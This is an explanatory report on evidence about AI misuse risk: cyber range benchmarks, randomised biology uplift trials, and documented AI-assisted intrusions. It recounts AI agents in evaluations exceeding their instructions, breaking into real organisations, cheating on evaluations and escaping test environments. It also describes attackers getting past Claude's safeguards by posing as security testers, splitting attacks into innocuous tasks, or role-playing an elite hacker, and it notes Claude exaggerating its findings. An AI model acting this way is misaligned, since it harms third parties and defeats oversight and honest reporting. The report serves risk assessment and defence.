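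Direct comparisons between AI and people go out of date quickly. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) describes an April 2025 contest held by Hack The Box, a company that sells security training. AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges, matching the 403 human teams, but people did far better on the final, multi-step challenges. The company published the result while launching a product, and the contest used a set of challenges instead of a working network. It also took place a year before any model finished The Last Ones, so it is weak evidence that people still have the advantage on long attacks.

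The British government is now trying AI models in its own cyber defence. One reason, given in its paper *When AI leaves the lab*, is that tests in artificial environments provide only a limited understanding of real-world use.

### Tests that reached real organisations

Some of the clearest evidence about live targets came from accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and reached its production systems. According to the CSIS primer, the models took information that helped them cheat on their evaluation, and other developers' models later escaped controlled cyber tests.

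AISI had a similar incident. During a routine cyber evaluation, agents took what AISI calls "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". According to OpenAI, the agents' task was to break into three connected simulated networks, and their instructions named the networks they could attack and several systems they could not. AISI identified 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involving another developer's models. AISI later investigated why one of those models, Claude Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets people through software or services they rely on.

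The Hugging Face break-in shows that models can succeed where no test designer has left them a route, because a real company's network has real defences and was not built to be solvable. In at least this one case, the skills that a cyber test measures were enough to break into a working company.

But these cases don't show how often malicious people would succeed, because calculating that rate would require knowing how many real systems the agents tried and failed to enter. One break-in could come from ten attempts or ten thousand, and failed attempts are less likely to attract attention. The same limit applies to the 19 events at AISI, which are also a count of incidents.

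The conditions also differed from those of a crime. The agents had a tester's computing budget, and in the AISI case their safeguards were off, whereas a criminal would have to pay for computing and get around the safeguards. The agents were trying to do well on a test, so they had no reason to choose the victims a criminal would choose, demand money or cause damage. The incidents therefore offer some evidence about p, but none about how many attackers there would be, how often they would try or how much harm they would do.

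Simulations let testers count failures as well as successes. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. How often a model goes beyond its instructions matters for the risk of accidents, but a malicious user would tell the model to attack.

### From a solved range to a real network

For an attacker who can use the model without safeguards, the chance of success against a real organisation is roughly

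p = P(getting in) × P(reaching the goal from inside) × P(not being stopped in time)

A range result is mainly evidence about the middle factor. The Last Ones and Zero Energy were designed with no one trying to stop the model, so the last factor was close to 1.

A model's speed can matter a great deal when defenders are watching. Suppose a company's security staff expel intruders after 24 hours on average, with the same chance in every hour. An attack that takes T hours then goes unstopped with probability e^(−T/24). At the models' median times on Zero Energy, that probability is 17% for GPT-6 Astra and 53% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models have a perfect record on the range, but GPT-6.2 Astra would be about three times as likely to succeed against this company. Against a company with no monitoring, they would do equally well.

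Cost also affects the number of attempts. At $168 each, the 200 attempts a year by the ransomware gang in the earlier example would cost about $34,000, while the gang would collect roughly $600,000 a year in ransoms. The gang would need a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra with no working safeguards, which it could not simply buy in December 2026. According to Help Net Security, Haigh expects open models of similar ability during 2027.

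The strength of a range result as evidence of risk also depends on whether the attacker can choose the target. A ransomware gang can try hundreds of companies and needs only a few that are easier to break into than the range. Haigh's remark that many real networks may be less secure than Zero Energy is therefore worrying for ransomware, even if the best-defended companies are safe. A state that wants to shut down one power company has to get past that company's defences. If the company has staff watching its network around the clock, a perfect score on a range with no defenders is only weak evidence that the attack would work.

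## Laboratory and planning trials with human participants

Biology has no equivalent of a cyber range, so researchers set harmless tasks that use skills an attacker would need, and compare how people perform with and without an AI model. Most of these human uplift trials decide at random who gets the model, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from the model. The word "uplift" implies an improvement, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as its main label because the evidence does not always show one.

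Trials with human participants are slow. The largest laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a co-author's reflections published by METR (2026). Four leading models came out while it was running. Cyber range tests, by contrast, are cheap enough to repeat for every new model.

### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports that trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. Righetti, who made the GovAI estimates discussed earlier, was one of the paper's two senior authors. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and about four in five were undergraduates. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to a group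 with AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks, which were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and the materials for one task did not carry over to the next, so nobody could make anything dangerous. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

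The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The researchers blocked the internet group from using AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Hong and colleagues chose the main outcome in advance, which was completing all three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them, a difference that chance could easily produce.

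Other measures favoured the AI group somewhat. In the cell task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants and reached it only among those who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except finishing the DNA task.

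After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The model's estimate for the whole three-task core sequence is only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), compared with the 2.9 that would result from applying the 1.42 gain three times in a row. People who succeed at one task tend to succeed at others, and the AI group did no better on the DNA task.

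### What nine successes can show

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but there were only nine successes in total. One more or fewer would change a group's rate by 1.3 percentage points. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. That would be a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and detecting it four times out of five would take more than 300 people in each group.

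The trial gives better evidence about absolute gains than relative ones. A standard calculation from the nine successes puts the effect of AI on the success rate between a 10-percentage-point decrease and a 7-point increase. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a gain on these tasks as large as Righetti's 10-point warning threshold. But the risk chain depends on the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it, which could be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are consistent with a model that multiplied novices' success rate by 2.5 and with one that had no effect.

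According to METR, another benefit of the trial was an estimate of how well novices do without AI, on which experts had disagreed widely. The estimate of 6.6% is higher than the 1% Righetti had guessed for graduates, but the two are not directly comparable, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through all of them.

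### How forecasters used the result

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's outcome. Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters' were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%.

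The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. A surprising result from the best available trial therefore changed the median by much less than the forecasters differed from one another.

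Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters about a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory therefore slightly more than doubled the estimated risk, an elasticity of about 0.5, compared with 1 for the simple product in the risk chain. This may be partly because the question covered accidental outbreaks, which help for novices would hardly affect. Forecasters may also have thought that most of the danger comes from people who are already skilled.

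### Gains on written work

Trials in which participants only write a plan or answer questions are cheaper than laboratory trials, and researchers have run more of them. In a 2024 RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 36 people played attackers planning a large biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Users of one model scored slightly below the internet-only participants and users of the other slightly above, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models were public versions that often refused to help, and they are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey, also at RAND, argued that models could already guide motivated users towards a weapon, but they relied on examples and had no comparison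 group.

In 2024, OpenAI ran an early trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students, using a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Later results are stronger. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, AISI reported in December 2025 that leading models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria. In AISI's comparison of novices, the figure usually given is that those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the gain depends on how many succeed without a model. If 10% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds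 would mean 34% with a model, or 3.4 times as many. If 50% did, it would mean 82%, or 1.6 times as many.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based biology tests in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test, Hindustan Times reports scores of 28% for novices with models and 22% for experts, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. Novices with models therefore scored only about half as high as the models did alone.

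Anthropic's 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with 33 biologists who had doctorates. Those using a model earned 64% of the available marks for their written protocols, significantly more than the 37% earned by those with only the internet, but the graders considered none of the plans fully workable. In the Beam trial described earlier, almost every novice scored zero.

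| Trial | Participants | What they did | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 36 people of mixed expertise | Planned an attack | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Wrote answers | Up 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10, not significant |
| AISI, 2025 | Novices | Wrote a protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible one |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | Answered test questions | 4.16 times as accurate |
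| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 experts | Wrote protocols | 0.64 against 0.37 of the marks |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core tasks |

The written trials show no clear gain with the models of 2023 and large gains with recent ones. The one large laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so the age of the models could explain part of the difference between written and laboratory results. It cannot explain all of it. As METR's account notes, OpenAI's o3, which participants in the laboratory trial could use, had already outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Written trials also depend on graders' judgement of whether a protocol would work, and normally nobody tests the protocol.

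### Why good answers did not produce results

Hong and colleagues think that tests like VCT, which experts write in expert language, overstate what a model offers a beginner. A novice may not ask a precise question or notice a wrong answer, as an expert would. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine. In a randomised trial, nearly 1,300 people had to identify a likely illness from a written scenario and decide what to do about it. AI models do very well on medical exams, but people who used one decided no better than people who relied on other sources. The AI users often did not know which details to give the model, and its replies mixed good advice with bad.

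Inexperience with AI may have contributed. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, though doing so might have helped them see what had gone wrong. However, people who used the models more did not do better on the cell task, so extra use alone would probably not have helped.

Many biologists would blame a lack of hands-on skill. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* compares laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching a skilled person and failing many times. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this view, because a video shows what hands should do. Jia, Bostock and Mak's *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, however, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this argument some support too, because more than half of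 the internet group taught themselves to grow cells within eight weeks, a task people traditionally learn from a mentor.

The best evidence about the cause comes from the participants' records. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right method. This step takes reading and reasoning, so a chatbot ought to be good at it. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the correct ones. But many had asked for several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used the right method.

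Twelve people completed the task. That is 21% of the 56 at the hands-on stage, which suggests that manual skill was the main obstacle, but 41% of the 29 who started with the right choices. If all 60 had started with the right choices and done as well as those 29, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have succeeded, twice as many as did. The true number might be lower, since people who made the right choices may also have been better in the laboratory.

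The distinction matters for forecasting because a lack of manual skill might persist as models improve, while wrong advice is likely to become rarer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly written questions. This suggests that a repeat of the trial would find a larger effect, but the reanalysis does not show one because it tested the models' advice without new participants.

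No laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to be public. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected about 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Their original forecasts were too high, but the new ones may be too low because the forecasters made them before the reanalysis appeared.

Two developments from November 2026 could change what such a trial would measure. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw laboratory data, including ambiguous images. The benchmark tests the kind of troubleshooting that a novice needs, but it has no human participants. In Shanghai, scientists built a laboratory in which AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the equipment. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity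 for labs run by AI agents* that people still built the laboratory, prepared supplies and dealt with some breakdowns, and that the scientists did not measure how much it would help a novice. If such laboratories become common, a person's manual skill will matter less, and trials like the one in Massachusetts will be weaker evidence about risk.

### Experts

Most of the trial evidence concerns novices, and no laboratory trial of AI help for experienced biologists seems to exist. METR explains that expert teams are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and studies of dangerous research need closer oversight. The Massachusetts trial directly addressed only one kind of threat, a beginner trying to do laboratory work.

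The few written trials suggest that experts may gain more than beginners. In OpenAI's trial, the experts' gain in accuracy was more than three times the students', although chance could explain that difference. Experts are better able to reject a bad answer.

The strongest demonstration of what experts can do with AI is the genome-design work mentioned earlier, which produced 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* attributes it to Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation, and names the tools as Evo 1 and Evo 2, which are models for genetic sequences rather than chatbots. A fairly small model of this type can be enough if researchers train it on suitable data. The scientists still needed a specialist laboratory, and the study had no comparison group of equally skilled people working without AI. It therefore shows the minimum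 a strong team can now achieve, but it provides no uplift figure for the risk chain.

### Design problems

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human uplift trials, and grouped the difficulties those people described into nine categories. The table lists each category alongside the Massachusetts trial.

| Problem | What can go wrong | In the Massachusetts trial |
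|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The tasks cover only part of what an attacker must do | Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory |
| Control group | The result depends on which tools the comparison group may use | Internet without AI |
| Recruitment | Real attackers do not volunteer | Mostly students from the Boston area |
| AI literacy | People differ in how well they use AI, and they improve over time | Four hours of training |
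| A changing model | Developers update the model during the study | GPT-5 became available in August, partway through |
| Interference | The control group uses AI secretly, or the groups share tips | Four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasional use |
| Expectations | People know whether they have AI, which may change how hard they try | Only the assessors were unaware of the groups |
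| Documentation | Secrecy hides how the trial worked | Hong and colleagues published their methods and analysis code |
| Interpretation | One result on one model is hard to extend to later ones | Models from mid-2025 |

These problems bias the results in different directions. Supplying materials and a laboratory makes success more common than it would be for a real attacker working alone. Testing beginners who have not learned to use AI well makes a model look less useful than it might be after six months of practice. Volunteers may give up sooner than someone with a strong motive, or work more steadily because they are being paid. According to METR's account, nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

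A trial that covers one route to a weapon cannot rule out help with another, and one of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned against reading a null result as if it did. Secrecy makes such misreadings more likely. Another interviewee complained that developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a detailed plan. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, asks developers to state what a trial was large enough to detect, particularly when it was small.

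*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a trial with ten volunteers and recommends describing in detail how AI changes the way people work, rather than looking for a statistically significant difference, because regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. The reanalysis of the DNA task supports this, since the notebooks gave more information about the cause of failure than the completion rates did. But developers' thresholds depend on whether a model gives "meaningful" or "significant" help, and a detailed description of ten people is not enough to estimate how often that help would turn failure into success.

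### Human trials in cybersecurity

Researchers also run uplift trials for hacking, though published results are hard to find. Paskov and colleagues interviewed someone who was working on a study in which volunteers act as attackers in a simulated environment. This person worried that the environment might not be realistic enough for the result to matter.

Trials with human participants matter less where an AI agent can do the whole job. GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest cyber range without help. A novice using the same model without safeguards could start it and leave it to run, so the agent's own success rate is a reasonable estimate of the novice's. In biology, somebody has to do the laboratory work, so the novice's own performance still matters. Even on written questions, novices with models scored about half as well as the models did alone.

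Trials with people would still be useful for attacks that agents cannot finish. GPT-6 Astra did not solve most of Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges, and a skilled hacker might get past the points where it stopped. Only a trial that pairs hackers with the model could measure how often they do. A trial with beginners could also help estimate N, the number of people able to attempt an attack, by showing how many can get an agent running against a target.

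## Observed AI-assisted intrusions as a check on cyber scores

The laboratory trials compared people with and without AI but involved no real attacks. In cybersecurity the position is nearly the reverse. Criminals and spies already use AI models to break into real organisations, and investigators publish what they find, but nobody knows what the same attackers would have done without the models. Even so, these cases allow a check on test scores that biology lacks. If the scores are a good guide to risk, real attacks should have changed as the scores rose:

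- Timing: attackers should start using models for a task soon after tests show that the models they can get are able to do it.
- Steps: attackers should use models for the parts of an attack that the tests measure.
- Quantity: attempts, success rates or losses should change by about as much as an estimate based on the scores predicts.

Attackers could meet the first two expectations without doing more damage than before, so a risk estimate depends most on the check on quantity.

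### Anthropic's study of banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated monitoring and human investigators had found the accounts. Anthropic summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 methods and all 14 of the catalogue's categories. Guru and colleagues kept only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the 832 are not a random sample of the banned accounts.

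Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100 on a scale Anthropic designed. The score adds together how threatening the person seems, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. With several hundred accounts in the study, a rise that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

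The score adds its components, whereas the risk chain multiplies its steps, so someone who builds working malware with Claude and never uses it can get a substantial score without having harmed anybody. Guru and colleagues chose a sum so that such people would still show up, and they state that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. The rise from 33% to 56% therefore does not show that more attacks succeeded.

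Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase, so it may not reflect a rise in dangerous users either. The odds of a medium or higher score rose from about 0.50 to about 1.28, a factor of 2.5. If Anthropic had become 2.5 times better at catching more dangerous accounts relative to less dangerous ones, the odds would have risen by the same amount even if who was misusing the model had not changed. That seems possible, since Anthropic was improving its detection throughout the period, but Guru and colleagues do not estimate the size of the effect.

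The score may also rise as models improve, because one of its components is the model's own contribution. The same request could earn more points when a better model answers it. The scoring also gives the most weight to certain methods, including moving from one computer to another inside a network. Accounts that used Claude for this should therefore score higher, and the 54 that did averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole group.

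The simpler measures changed less. The median account used 16 of the catalogue's methods in both halves of the year. Searching for user accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while tool building fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. This looks like a modest shift from preparing attacks to carrying them out. These figures still depend on which accounts Anthropic caught, though not on the risk score.

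### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. It calls the attackers GTG-1002 and believes that the Chinese state sponsored them. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

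The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually and gave them to several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from exploring a system to attacking it. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes on review and approval.

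Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the number and pace of its requests, which came at up to several per second. This estimate measures effort, and the remaining 10–20% may have mattered more than its share suggests because it included choosing the victims and deciding when to go further. Claude also exaggerated its results, claiming to have login details that did not work and presenting public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check everything.

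Outsiders have little evidence for judging this account. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other investigators could look for in their own records. The company also has mixed incentives. Reporting that a foreign state used its product to break into government agencies is embarrassing, but it also advertises how capable the product is, and Anthropic uses the report to urge security teams to adopt AI for defence.

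### The breach of Mexican government agencies

An outside firm, the Israeli start-up Gambit Security, discovered the next large case. According to its research, reported in February in Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), an unknown person told Claude, in Spanish, to act as an elite hacker and stole a large quantity of tax and voter data. A news report quoted by Schneier in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* adds that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent, then complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks.

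Gambit's full technical report followed in April. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* says the report describes a single attacker, active from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, who broke into nine government organisations and stole hundreds of millions of citizen records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so this must mean several records per person. The attacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that Claude Code accounted for about 75% of the commands sent to government computers, and Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* reports that the attacker exploited at least 20 security flaws.

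This case has better support than GTG-1002, because Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. Two organisations with different evidence therefore agree that somebody used Claude in the attack. The agency count, the record count and the 75% figure all come from Gambit.

### The cases of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new and says they are not typical, so they are evidence of what attackers can do with AI but not of what most attackers do.

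In one case, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 spied on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It seemed especially interested in military drones. The group had automated much of its work, from registering websites and sending phishing emails to sorting stolen data. When a security product detected one of its malicious programs, AI agents rewrote the program until nothing detected it. Attackers normally have more work to do once defenders learn to recognise their tools, and automated rewriting removes much of that work. Human operators mainly adjusted the agents' instructions.

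Other cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. It also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all of this work. In a separate attack, the criminals went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

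The cases also involve less experienced people. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. A lone French-speaking activist used stolen access to AI models in a month-long campaign against political parties and media outlets, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

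Parts of these accounts have outside support. In July 2026 Microsoft published a report on GTG-20006's method of attacking hotel guests through hotel Wi-Fi, and Anthropic's identification of the group fits public reporting that links it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. This time Anthropic also published technical traces that other investigators can use to look for the same attackers. The evidence for what the models did, unlike the evidence for what happened to the victims, comes mostly from Anthropic's own records.

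### How much of this others can confirm

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online database, collects published reports of attacks in which somebody states or credibly suspects that AI was involved. By 17 November 2026 it held 289 cases and graded 146 of them as confirmed, meaning that the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator had stated that the attackers used AI and had evidence for it. Only 57 of the 289 had reports from two or more independent publishers, so GTG-1002, which rests on a single organisation's word, is fairly typical.

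The evidence is often indirect. CNews' *Гибридный заход* (2026) cites F6, a Russian security company, which found nine state-linked groups using AI against Russian organisations in 2026 and names two for 2025. For one of the nine, F6 inferred the use of AI from the format of the comments in a malicious script. For another, it found traces of an AI hacking tool on a server the group used. The traces are better evidence of AI use than the comments, but neither shows how much AI contributed to a successful attack.

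Politicians sometimes attribute attacks to AI before investigators have finished. On 27 November 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions said some of its online services were disrupted, and it later confirmed a cyber attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the prime minister told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. The government had not identified a specific tool, and according to the article, the prime minister's statement is not a forensic finding.

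### Did field use follow the scores?

The database also records whether the AI carried out part of the attack itself or only helped a person, for example by writing text or cloning a voice.

| Year | Published cases | AI did part of the attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

Cases in which AI carried out attack work appeared towards the end of the two-year rise in Cybench scores. This timing fits the scores, but any two things that increase over the same few years will match in this way. Security companies also look harder for AI use in attacks now than they did in 2023, and journalists are more likely to write about it. A more demanding test is whether particular gains in ability came before particular changes in attacks.

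Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 campaign seven months before any model finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two weeks after the detection, could reliably complete only 16-minute tasks on AISI's measure. Models of roughly that ability still did most of the work in several successful intrusions. The attackers' software divided the job into short tasks, people made the decisions that the model could not, and only a few of the 30 targets had to be weak enough to breach. It would therefore have been wrong in September 2025 to take failure on the range as a sign of safety.

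British and American government agencies give clearer dates for 2026. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's NCSC had seen this rise since September. The NCSC attributes it to freely available hacking frameworks, used with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. These frameworks connect a model to ordinary hacking tools so that it can plan, act and respond to the results. Security testers originally built them for legitimate work. ARTEX, the framework attracting the most attention, was reportedly used in an October attack that compromised the European Commission. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the FBI dates the criminal use of ARTEX to August or earlier.

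In July, the downloadable model Kimi K3 had finished The Last Ones in one of ten runs, and the rise in attacks began within about two months of that result. This timing is roughly what we would expect if misuse is predicted by the scores of models criminals can obtain, rather than those of the best model in existence. The match is only suggestive, because the NCSC did not name any particular model in its explanation, as Martin reports it, and the release of convenient frameworks could have caused the rise without any improvement in the models. The rise does fit an earlier NCSC forecast to 2027, that the spread of AI tools was highly likely to give more state and non-state attackers access to AI-enabled intrusion.

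Google reported a further step in November. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Google's own Gemini, so it depends less on one provider's accounts than Anthropic's reports do. According to Help Net Security's summary, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google's analysts found a system on an exposed server that turned newly released software patches into attacks on sites that had not yet installed them. No person was involved in finding the flaw, writing the exploit or launching it. F6 had said in October that it had never seen a fully autonomous attack in real conditions, because such attacks were too expensive and complex. Both can be right, since Google's case covers only part of an operation and somebody still had to build the system and use what it stole.

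The field cases do not test the highest scores, such as Mythos Preview's on The Last Ones, because they involved different models. Anthropic's September 2026 cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one involved Fable or Mythos, its strongest models, and that was a case of illicit distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. The Mexican attacker's second model, GPT-4.1, was released in April 2025.

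The gap may exist because the safeguards on the strongest models worked, because attackers didn't need anything better, or because Anthropic missed some misuse. At least one criminal, a Russian-speaking actor who had broken into an AI company, tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and Anthropic reports that all of them failed. This suggests that restricted access explains part of the gap. It also means that the absence of Mythos from the case files is weak evidence about what criminals would do with a similar model that had no safeguards. The timing check at the level of GPT-6.2 Astra can begin only when open models reach that level, which the NCSC's Peter Haigh expects in 2027.

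### Do attackers use models for what the tests measure?

The best figures on observed AI-assisted intrusions come from Anthropic's 832 accounts, although they predate the rise of the frameworks. The table compares what people used Claude for with what hacking tests cover.

| Kind of help | Share of the accounts | Coverage in common hacking tests |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding or disabling defences | 84.4% | Very little, because most tests have no defenders |
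| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% | Partial, through tasks that require working exploits |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% | Good, since taking data is the usual goal of a range |
| Gaining higher privileges or causing damage | 22.5% | Good for privileges, little for damage |
| Moving through a network already entered | 6.5% | Good, and central to range tests |

Range results are a poor measure of current misuse. Ranges are the most realistic tests available, but they mostly measure the ability to move through networks, which only about one account in fifteen used. The Last Ones does not score avoiding detection at all, though it is the most common kind of help in the table. The mismatch is somewhat smaller than it looks, because that category is very broad and includes routine steps such as disguising a program's code. Some attackers may also have moved through networks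 with tools that Anthropic could not see.

The match has probably improved since March 2026. In the September cases, agents ran commands inside victims' networks, stole login details and moved between systems, as they must in a range test. In the earlier study, these methods were three to five times as common among the highest-scoring accounts as among the rest. Range tests may therefore describe the most dangerous attackers better than average attackers. The score gives extra weight to some of these methods, though, so the September cases are better evidence for this than the study is.

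Observed intrusions differ more from the benchmarks in how attackers get in. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* says the frameworks mostly exploit leaked or default passwords, badly configured systems and weaknesses in the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions also began with stolen credentials. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* reports that Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, a security company, describe agents that scan exposed systems, try credentials and adapt when blocked, sometimes within minutes. ExploitBench and ExploitGym require attacking Chrome or Linux, which is far harder than logging in with a leaked password.

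A model could therefore improve a great deal on the hardest benchmarks without changing most attacks, because most attackers would not use the new ability. One exception is the Chinese-speaking group with the undergraduates, which used Claude to search security products for unknown flaws around the clock. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Exploit benchmarks measure an ability that this group uses. Skilled attackers are a minority, but they can break into targets that leaked passwords do not open.

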